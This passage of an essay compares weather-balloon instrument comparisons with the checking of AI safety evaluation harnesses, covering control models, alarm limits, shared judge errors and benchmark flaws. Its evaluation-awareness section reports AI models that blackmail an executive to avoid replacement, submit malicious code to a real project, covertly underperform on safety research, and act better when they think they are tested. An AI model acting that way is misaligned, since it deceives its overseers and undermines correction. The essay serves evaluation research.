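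If no known mechanism explains the offset, the organiser has to show that it is stable on models that weren't used to estimate it. The test in the table above does this by leaving out each model in turn, predicting its change from the others and comparing the prediction with the measured change. The organiser should set the largest acceptable error beforehand and include models from several developers, since closely related models may react alike.

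The spread of the changes also shows how uncertain a correction would be for a new model. If the changes of *m* models have a standard deviation *s*, the standard uncertainty for the next one is

$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{m}}$$

provided the new model resembles those already tested. For the five sycophancy results, *s* is 12.9 points and the uncertainty 14.1, so a corrected score would be almost useless. If the five changes had been 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 points, the uncertainty would be 0.8, and subtracting 5 points would clearly help.

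An offset that fails this test should not be used to correct any score. The organiser can still publish each model's result under each harness, so that users of a particular combination have the result they need. If an offset passes, the report should give the original score beside the corrected one, with the amount subtracted and its uncertainty, so that a later analyst can undo the correction if it turns out to be wrong.

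## Keeping results comparable as instruments and models change

A correction from a comparison applies only to the versions tested. Manufacturers revise their radiosondes and software between WMO campaigns, and stations make new mistakes with familiar instruments. To catch such changes, forecasting centres compare daily readings with a forecast, and some stations fly the old and new radiosondes together when they switch.

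### Daily comparison with a forecast

ECMWF uses the differences between radiosonde readings and its short-range forecast for monitoring as well as corrections, and averages them by radiosonde type, height and latitude. In its assessment of 2015 and 2016, single temperature readings from the best types typically differed from the forecast by about 0.6 K at the heights where the two agreed most closely. Averaging 1,000 independent flights reduces the random part of this difference to about 0.02 K, so even a small constant difference is detectable.

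Monitoring also finds mistakes that rarely happen in a campaign, where specialists handle the instruments. Early in 2016, ECMWF staff noticed that heights reported by a station on the Greenland ice sheet were about 35 m too high. The station had taken its elevation from GPS, which by default measures height above an idealised ellipsoid, not sea level. The two differ by about 44 m there. After a researcher changed the setting, the readings fitted the forecast much better. About 80 stations worldwide had average height differences of 15 m or more.

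Switching to a new radiosonde can cause errors even if the radiosonde works perfectly. In March 2015, stations in Saudi Arabia changed from Vaisala's RS92 to its RS41, and height errors grew at some of them. The standard RS41 has no pressure sensor, so its software calculates pressure from a barometer reading at the ground. Those stations had apparently entered their general altitude instead of the barometer's. Staff did not correct the setting at three of them until early 2017.

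An error at a few stations can show up in the statistics of a whole country. Ingleby noticed an odd pattern in the wind data from almost 100 Chinese stations, then split the map into smaller areas to find the source. One station's wind directions were off by about 10°, very likely because its tracking radar was misaligned, and three others were off by more than 5°. ECMWF told the Chinese weather service, which made corrections.

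### When the forecast is wrong

When a radiosonde reading differs from a forecast, the error can also be in the forecast. In the lowest 3 km of the tropical atmosphere, radiosondes read 0.2 to 0.5 K warmer than ECMWF's forecast. ECMWF attributes this mainly to its weather model, which produced too much cloud there. Near 200 hPa, the forecast had a warm bias from aircraft thermometers, and leaving out the aircraft data changed the forecast by about 0.2 K.

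Even the monitoring software can create an apparent change. In November 2016, ECMWF adopted a different formula for converting humidity readings, and the apparent humidity biases in the tropical upper troposphere shrank significantly, although nobody had changed the radiosondes.

Analysts can often separate these causes by checking where the difference appears. A forecast error affects all radiosonde types in a region, an instrument error appears wherever stations fly the faulty type, and a wrong setting affects one station. The JinYang radiosonde, for example, matched the forecast much less closely in India than in South Korea, so the instrument alone cannot explain its poor results in India. The method is weaker where a whole region flies one country's radiosondes, as Russia does, because a regional forecast error then looks like an instrument error.

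### Flying the old and new radiosonde together

Vaisala stopped making the RS92 radiosonde at the end of 2017. It had about 30% of the world market, and most of GRUAN's 27 sites used it. *On the Accuracy of Vaisala RS41 versus RS92 Upper-Air Temperature and Humidity* (Sun and Reale, 2020) compares the two radiosondes worldwide by how much each differs from forecast-model output, so they don't need to fly together. Flying both on one balloon is more direct because forecast errors don't affect the comparison.

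*Managing the transition from Vaisala RS92 to RS41 radiosondes* (Dirksen, Bodeker and colleagues, 2020) reports that GRUAN's lead centre recommended a shared flight of both models every week or two for two years, half by day and half by night, to cover each season twice. An earlier Japanese study had judged 120 flights spread over the seasons more than sufficient. Two years of weekly flights would give 104, which is close to that number, but fortnightly flights would give only 52. Sites with similar climates could share the work. By September 2019, the network had made about 1,500 shared flights.

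The American contribution, RIVAL, took place at sites in Oklahoma, northern Alaska and the Azores. *Radiosonde Intercomparison and Validation (RIVAL) Field Campaign Report* (Borg, Dirksen and colleagues, 2022) records 183 shared flights between February 2018 and January 2022. In 79 cases, the teams launched a second balloon carrying another RS41 forty minutes later to measure how much the air had changed.

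Bad weather and staff shortages limited the campaign's Alaska flights to 19, all by day. The teams timed launches to match a satellite that needed fairly clear skies, so the data are probably of little use for judging how the two models differ after passing through thick cloud. The RS92s began to expire in 2019, and by late 2021 they were failing more often, which ended the campaign. Some of the raw files needed for reprocessing were unavailable. Borg and colleagues were still analysing the data and gave no figure for the difference between the models.

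Dirksen and colleagues compared the RS92 and RS41 on 224 shared flights at Lindenberg. At night the two instruments' temperatures agreed within 0.1 K. By day the RS92 read warmer in the stratosphere, by up to about 0.6 K at 35 km. The RS41's humidity readings were up to about 8% higher than the RS92's.

Some of the daytime gap comes from software, because the team used GRUAN's processing for the RS92 and Vaisala's for the RS41. In the later comparison by von Rohden and colleagues, GRUAN's processing made daytime RS41 temperatures at 35 km 0.35 K higher than Vaisala's. If that applies to the Lindenberg flights, using GRUAN's processing for both radiosondes would reduce the gap from 0.6 K to about 0.25 K. A station that changed its radiosonde and its software on the same day could not separate the two effects without the raw data.

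### A false cooling trend

Small instrument changes can add up to a false climate trend if nobody accounts for them. In the early 2000s, radiosonde records showed almost no warming of the tropical troposphere since 1979, although the surface had warmed and climate models predicted that the air above would warm too. *Radiosonde Daytime Biases and Late-20th Century Warming* (Sherwood, 2005) traced much of the discrepancy to sunlight heating the thermometers.

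The team compared daytime and night-time flights at the same stations. In the troposphere away from the ground, the real temperature difference between day and night is at most about 1 °C, and physical arguments suggested that it could not have changed by more than about 0.02 °C per decade. A larger change in the measured difference must therefore come mostly from the instruments. The method needs no record of when each station changed its equipment, but it detects only errors that differ between day and night.

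Around 1971, daytime temperature readings near 300 hPa at ten tropical stations were about 0.5 °C warmer than night-time readings. The gap then shrank until the late 1990s, probably because manufacturers improved radiosondes by reducing or correcting for heating by sunlight. These changes lowered the daytime readings, making the air appear to cool.

The team calculated the correction to a trend by multiplying the false daytime cooling by the share of data from daytime flights. In the tropics that share was 84%, so a false daytime cooling of about 0.19 K per decade lowered the overall trend by 0.16 K per decade.

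| Region, 1979–1997 | Original trend (K per decade) | Corrected for solar heating |
|---|---|---|
| Tropics | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| Northern extratropics | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Southern extratropics | −0.07 | +0.01 |

Satellite data supported the correction. If the explanation was right, readings from tropical stations that launched radiosondes only by day should have cooled relative to satellite data by 0.12 K per decade more than readings from stations that also launched at night. The measured difference was 0.13 K per decade.

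Earlier researchers had looked for sudden jumps in each station's record and found little net effect on tropospheric trends. They probably missed the solar error because it changed in many small steps. From 1979 to 1997, 79% of stations showed a significant change in the gap between day and night readings, but most tropical stations had too few night flights to detect a jump in that gap.

Sherwood cautioned that other errors remained, and the corrected trend for the southern extratropics since 1959 looked unrealistically high. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), still cited the result as evidence of significant remaining problems in the radiosonde records. Sherwood, Meyer and colleagues (2008), in *Robust Tropospheric Warming Revealed by Iteratively Homogenized Radiosonde Data*, then adjusted the records of 527 stations with a different method and again found warming. The two studies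 share a lead author, but RHARM's adjustments also increased the tropical warming trend.

### METR's change of software

AI evaluators face the same risk when they revise a test that they are using to follow a trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 METR replaced its software and part of its task set, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows the effect of each change. METR's tests measure ability, but a safety test could change in the same way.

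To isolate the effect of the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both its own program, Vivaria, and the UK AI Security Institute's program, Inspect.

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

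The average change is a drop of about 4%, with a standard uncertainty of about 12 percentage points, so these models give no usable offset between the two programs. When METR compared success rates task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts and tools suited them better. On the new tasks, o3's estimate was slightly higher with Inspect (119 minutes) than with Vivaria (116 minutes). Some of the changes in the table may therefore be noise or depend on the old tasks.

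METR attributes most of the overall revision to the new tasks and to noise. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because older models mostly moved down and newer ones up, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. As with the radiosondes, a change that affected old and new results differently altered the trend. In this case, readers can see both sets of results, because METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, labels them separately and links to the data and code.

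A change in the analysis can also affect some models more than others. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing a statistical mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its original series. Some were no longer available, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the harness, the software that lets models use tools. METR ran two models on the new tasks with the old harness before their developer withdrew them. An evaluator who plans to change harnesses should do the same with any model due to be withdrawn, and preferably run it with the new harness too.

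### No forecast for a safety score

ECMWF can check an unfamiliar radiosonde on its first day by comparing its readings with a forecast based on satellite data, aircraft data and atmospheric physics. No comparable forecast exists for how often a new AI model will give unsafe answers. If the measured rate falls from 9% for one model to 3% for its successor, the new model may be safer, or the evaluation harness may have stopped recording some failures. Extrapolating from older models would assume that the new model follows their trend, which is what the test is supposed to establish.

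The nearest substitute is to track published scores by harness. For each model, an analyst would subtract the other harnesses' median score from a given harness's score and check whether the difference jumps when that harness changes version. But Reuel and colleagues found that nearly all results come from a single party, so there is usually no score from another harness to compare. Several harnesses could also change together, for example if they share a judge.

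Evaluators can still check a harness by testing it on models that have not changed. These *control models* would be open-weight models that the evaluator stores and reruns with each new version of the harness. The evaluator should also store the software that runs the model and use the same type of hardware, since either could affect the answers. A control model cannot learn from leaked test items, so the same items remain usable for years.

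One control model is not enough to show how a new harness affects results. In the study by Bai and colleagues, attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 54.7% of the time in the OpenClaw harness and 23.8% in Hermes. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rate rose from 54.0% to 65.4%. An evaluator who moved from OpenClaw to Hermes and checked only GLM-5.2 would conclude that Hermes gives much lower rates, even though it gives a higher one for DeepSeek.

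Three control models from different developers are a reasonable minimum. Each should give unsafe answers to perhaps 20% of the items, because if a control almost never fails, its results can't show whether the harness is missing failures. The evaluator should also have each new version of the judge relabel the same set of old transcripts. If the labels change by more than the judge's usual inconsistency, the judge has changed.

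### How often to rerun, and when to investigate

A sensible schedule would include a short test with every harness release, and a full test every month and before any release that will produce published scores. The monthly test should run even if nobody has changed the harness, because a software library or a hosted judge may have changed without notice.

For the short test, 100 items on each of three controls would be enough to catch a gross fault, such as a broken answer parser. The full test could use 350 items on each control with three attempts per item, or 3,150 runs in all. At 200,000 tokens per run and $3 per million tokens, a full test of agents would cost about $1,900.

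The evaluator needs a baseline to judge the results against, such as the average of ten full tests with one fixed version of the harness. At an unsafe rate of 20%, the difference between a new test and this baseline has a standard uncertainty from chance alone of at most 1.3 percentage points for one control and 0.75 for the average of three controls.

Checking three controls and their average every month makes 48 comparisons a year. A limit of twice the standard uncertainty would cause about two false alarms a year, while a limit of three times the uncertainty would cause about one every eight years. Results between the two limits therefore justify repeating the test, and results beyond the upper limit justify an inquiry. The upper limit is about 2.2 points for the average and 3.9 for a single control. If the average truly shifted by 3 points, the measured change would exceed the 2.2-point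 limit about 85% of the time.

The baseline should stay the same across releases. If six successive releases each lower the score by half a point, comparing each with its predecessor would probably never raise an alarm, even though the sixth release is 3 points below the original version, which is over the limit. Many small steps of this kind hid the solar error in the radiosonde records.

An inquiry should begin with the settings, since the Saudi stations' errors came from a wrong altitude and not from the new radiosonde. If the settings are correct, rescoring the stored outputs shows whether the judge caused the shift. If the shift comes from an intended improvement, such as a better prompt, the evaluator should keep the new version and publish the size of the shift. Vaisala publishes a similar record for the RS41, a dated list of changes with a column for their effect on data continuity.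 Most of the recent entries in that column are "None". A harness's release notes could use the same column for the measured change in each control model's results.

### Replacing control models

A frozen control model eventually stops resembling the models that people use, so its stable scores can give false reassurance. Suppose a new harness lets an agent hand work to several copies of itself. An old control model that never uses this feature would score the same as before, even if the feature makes current models much less safe.

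Evaluators can reduce this risk by running the old and new harnesses in parallel on current models, much as stations flew the RS92 beside the RS41. Radiosonde sites needed two years because sunlight and humidity vary with the season. Seasons don't affect a harness, so its overlap needs a variety of models more than a long period. Evaluators could keep the old harness until they have run at least one new model from each major developer in both.

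The controls also need replacing, perhaps one a year, with each new control running alongside the old ones for several months first. If all three were replaced at once, there would be no way to tell whether a change in results came from the harness or from the new controls.

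## When agreement between harnesses is misleading

Five harnesses can agree on every model's score and all be wrong. The consistency test compares their results only with one another, so it can't detect an error they share. It also can't show whether the scores reflect how a model behaves in ordinary use, or whether each laboratory entered the harness it normally uses.

### Models that recognise a test

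Air temperature is the same whether or not anyone measures it, but a language model receives the test as input and may behave better if it can detect that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to detect a test *evaluation awareness*.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92. Both the models and the people found tests easier to spot when the task involved an agent.

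Recognizing a test distorts a model's score only if it changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job in which it could blackmail an executive to prevent its replacement. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. But the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, and a model that was going to refuse anyway might also be more inclined to mention a test.

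In a UK AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall. If the model had attacked only because it thought nobody real was involved, the rate should have fallen, unless the model did not believe the statement. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. Their lower rate may mean that they are safer, or only that they recognised the scenario.

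A model can also react to the stated purpose of its work. OpenAI reports in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the prompt framed coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when it framed matched tasks as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work but did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The tasks were research work rather than safety tests, but a harness's prompt may also state a purpose. If a test of hacking skill began by mentioning safety research, a model like this might look less capable than it is, and every harness with the same opening would agree on the low score.

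A joint run could reveal that one harness looks more like a test than another. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers in 10% of runs it takes for real use and 2% of runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises harness A in 20% of runs and harness B in 60%, the measured rates of unsafe answers will be 8.4% and 5.2%. The organiser would see the 3.2-point gap and could look for its cause. But if the model recognised both harnesses in 60% of runs, both measured rates would be 5.2%, about half the rate in real use, and there would be no gap to investigate.

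To measure recognition directly, the organiser could mix the opening parts of transcripts from every harness with records of ordinary use and ask several models to pick out the tests. Counting how often a model mentions a test would take less work but be less reliable, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it and some harnesses record less of what the model writes. The organiser could then remove cues such as obviously invented company names from the most recognisable harness and run it again. If the unsafe rate rises, the cues were probably lowering it.

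This may be less worrying if a model can't reliably recognise tests, because it then has to behave well whenever it is in doubt, including during some real use. That reassurance weakens as models get better at telling tests from real use. It also leaves the rate of unsafe behaviour in real use unknown, and only records of real use can provide that rate.

### Errors that all the harnesses share

A weather network that flies one make of radiosonde has the same weakness. Most GRUAN stations once flew the RS92, whose humidity sensor read too dry in sunlight. Two neighbouring stations with RS92s could have agreed closely for years without anyone noticing the error, and finding it required a different kind of instrument.

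Shared errors make results look more certain than they are. Suppose the error of each harness has a standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two harnesses have a correlation ρ. The standard uncertainty of the average of *m* harnesses is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

while the typical spread that the organiser sees between harnesses is only σ√(1 − ρ). For five harnesses with σ = 3 percentage points, this gives:

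| Correlation between errors | Visible spread | Uncertainty of the average, assuming independence | Actual uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

In the last row the harnesses agree to within about a point, and an organiser who trusted that agreement would understate the uncertainty sevenfold.

AI laboratories could easily end up in the last row. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, has an official version that runs in Britain's Inspect software. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran AgentHarm's 44 basic tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. If five laboratories did the same, they would share the tasks, the software and the judge, so their agreement would show little more than that each had installed the software correctly.

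Harnesses can also share the same route to the model. Most benchmarks use the developer's programming interface, whereas most people use a website or app. Encarnación and colleagues found that, with web search off, ChatGPT's website was roughly 2 to 3 points less accurate than the programming interface on both of their benchmarks. With search on, the order reversed on one of the benchmarks. The model also often answered a prompt in one setting but refused it in the other. Five harnesses that all use the programming interface would miss these differences.

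The organiser can look for shared errors by grouping harnesses that share components. Suppose three harnesses with the same judge report unsafe rates of 4%, 4% and 5%, and two with another judge report 8% and 9%. The median is 5% only because more harnesses use the first judge. Having each judge rescore the other group's stored outputs would show whether the judges explain the gap. If all five harnesses use one judge, the organiser needs an outside check, such as expert labels or models with planted behaviours. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, also caution that model judges can add uncertainty unless people or task outcomes provide a check.

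Sharing components also has advantages. A laboratory that only wants to know which of two models is safer may reasonably prefer a common judge, because a judge that is equally strict with both won't change which one ranks as safer. The shared error matters more when a decision depends on the rate of unsafe answers itself, as with a rule against releasing a model whose rate is above 1%.

### Reproducible scores that measure the wrong thing

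Readers may misinterpret even a score without any of these errors. In July 2026 Wang, Han and colleagues published an audit of four agent-safety benchmarks. To test whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one benchmark in place of another, they ran the official code on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

In R-Judge, a model reads 571 stored records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Only five models have AgentDojo scores, so the main comparison covers 18 models on the other three tests. The table shows the highest-scoring model on each, where 1 is the best possible score.

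| Model | R-Judge: harmless records recognised | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Even if five laboratories reproduced all nine numbers exactly, which model ranks safest would still depend on the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B scored best on AgentHarm but labelled nearly every harmless record in R-Judge unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect limited ability, because an agent that tries a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Limited ability can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse on a science test and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

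R-Judge's headline score has a more basic fault. It uses F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690 without reading any of the records. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Even o3-mini scored only 0.702. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give the program 0.5, the same as random guessing.

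After allowing for general knowledge, the audit also found no significant link between any of the three safety scores and success at simulated retail tasks. With about 20 models, though, Wang and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.6. AgentHarm did correlate with a separate jailbreak test, at 0.72, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests count compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports AgentHarm as a measure of compliance but not of safety in general. Models with more knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44.

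A joint run with six models is large enough to compare harnesses on one test, but too small to show whether two tests measure related things. Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to recognise fewer harmless records in R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

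The audit ran each model once per benchmark, and its models are now old, so the individual scores matter less than the faults it found. An organiser can look for similar faults by testing a few trivial programs alongside the real models: one that refuses everything, one that does nothing and one that labels everything unsafe. If one of these programs, which cost almost nothing to run, beats a real model, the organiser needs to report a second measure with the score, such as the share of harmless tasks completed.

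Agreement also means little on a test that every model passes. If all pass rates are about 99%, as the highest were in the network's exercise on languages, results from different harnesses can hardly differ by more than a percentage point. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had lost much of their ability to distinguish between the best models.

Deciding what a benchmark means is arguably its designers' job, separate from comparing harnesses. Wang and colleagues stress that the disagreement doesn't invalidate any of the four benchmarks, since they test different behaviours. A joint run on AgentHarm would still be useful if its organiser described the result as compliance with harmful tasks. Calling it "agent safety" would overstate what the comparison had tested.

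### Tuning for the trial

Radiosonde manufacturers have commercial reasons to prepare for a campaign. Vaisala announced its 2010 result under the headline "Vaisala Wins WMO Radiosonde Intercomparison". A manufacturer could unfairly improve its result by adjusting the instrument during the campaign or by sending its best units.

WMO has fairly strong rules against the first. Nobody may change hardware or software during a comparison without the project leader's agreement. WMO's 1998 guidelines for radiosondes add that the other participants must be told of any change, and that at least one non-participant should help plan the comparison, to avoid bias. Under WMO's *Final Report* (2009), from a planning meeting for the 2010 campaign, manufacturers had one hour after each flight to submit their data and could see only their own readings until the analysis was complete. This left them little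 opportunity to adjust their results towards everyone else's. In 1999, experts had proposed that participants exchange measurements daily, which is nearly the opposite.

The choice of radiosondes is a bigger gap. In 2010, each manufacturer was to supply 40 radiosondes at its own expense and run its own system, but the campaign's rules did not require the radiosondes to come from ordinary production. The 1999 experts had written in a draft for tropical comparisons that radiosondes should be chosen "without regard to special instrument selection". ISO's humidity test uses sensors from mass-production batches, as does the draft of its sunlight test, ISO (2025).

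WMO's *Déclaration d'intérêt pour la participation à la comparaison OMM d'instruments de mesure* (2019) limited the next campaign to systems that would be on the market in 2021, the year then planned. That rule excludes prototypes but still allows hand-picked units. Neither this letter nor the later call for operators specifies how to choose the individual radiosondes, so the manufacturers seem to have kept that choice.

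Using independent operators in 2022 removed another advantage. In a 2013 British trial of Vaisala's old and new radiosondes, the company supplied all the hardware and its own staff launched the balloons under the Met Office's supervision (Met Office, 2014). WMO's plan for 2022 had the manufacturers train the operators, help with three test flights and then leave the site. They remained somewhat involved, because the plan called for a round-the-clock helpline and described the manufacturers' review of the data as essential for catching operators' mistakes early.

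Weather services can also check campaign results against daily monitoring. If a radiosonde type performs much better in a campaign than in thousands of routine flights, the manufacturer may have sent unusually good units, or the campaign staff may have handled them more carefully.

Every copy of a harness is identical, so an AI laboratory can't select its best units, but it can tune a harness much more easily than a manufacturer can tune a radiosonde. It might rewrite the prompt, raise the token limit or change the judge just for the joint run. A developer could also give the organiser's account a more cautious version of its model. Depositing a hash of the harness before the items arrive prevents later changes, but not earlier ones.

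The organiser can therefore ask each laboratory for the hash of the harness behind its latest published scores and compare it with the hash of the harness it entered. For closed models, the organiser can buy access through an ordinary account and repeat the 350 ordinary items. With three attempts per item and an unsafe rate near 5%, a gap of 3 percentage points between the two accounts would be about three times its standard uncertainty. An unannounced rerun with new items some months later would show whether a good result had lasted.

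If a laboratory repairs its judge to prepare for a joint run and keeps the repair, everyone who uses its scores benefits, just as weather services benefit when a manufacturer fixes a sensor before a campaign. The preparation is misleading only if the laboratory then goes back to the old version. The rules could allow any preparation as long as the laboratory either publishes its next scores with the harness it entered or reports what it has changed.

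### Harnesses with different purposes

Some evaluators may object to standardizing harnesses. A developer looking for the worst a model can do may make many attempts at each item with the safeguards off. An evaluator interested in ordinary users may ask once, with the safeguards on. If both used the same harness, at least one would not get the answer it needed. Variety also protects against shared errors, because a fault common to five similar harnesses may show up only in a sixth that works differently.

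These are good reasons not to make a standard harness compulsory, but a joint run does not need one. *Application areas and assessment tool for high performing operational radiosounding systems* (Martucci, 2019) describes the outcome of a WMO campaign as criteria for choosing the radiosondes best suited to different applications. The 2010 plan separated instruments by purpose. Everyday radiosondes were to fly 30 times each, and research instruments at least 10 times on separate balloons. After nearly four decades of comparisons, ten manufacturers still entered different systems in 2022.

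Comparisons can still reduce variety indirectly. When weather services buy the radiosondes that did well in a comparison, those makes gain a larger share of the network. An AI laboratory whose scores lie far from the median might likewise change its harness to avoid awkward questions, even if its scores were correct.

Publishing the results by purpose, without an overall ranking, would reduce that pressure. Suppose that, for the same model, the developer's harness finds unsafe answers on 30% of items and the ordinary-use harness finds them on 2%. The developer learns how much determined users could get out of the model, and the public learns how often ordinary requests go wrong. The organiser would need to look for an error only if the owners of both harnesses said they were measuring the same thing.
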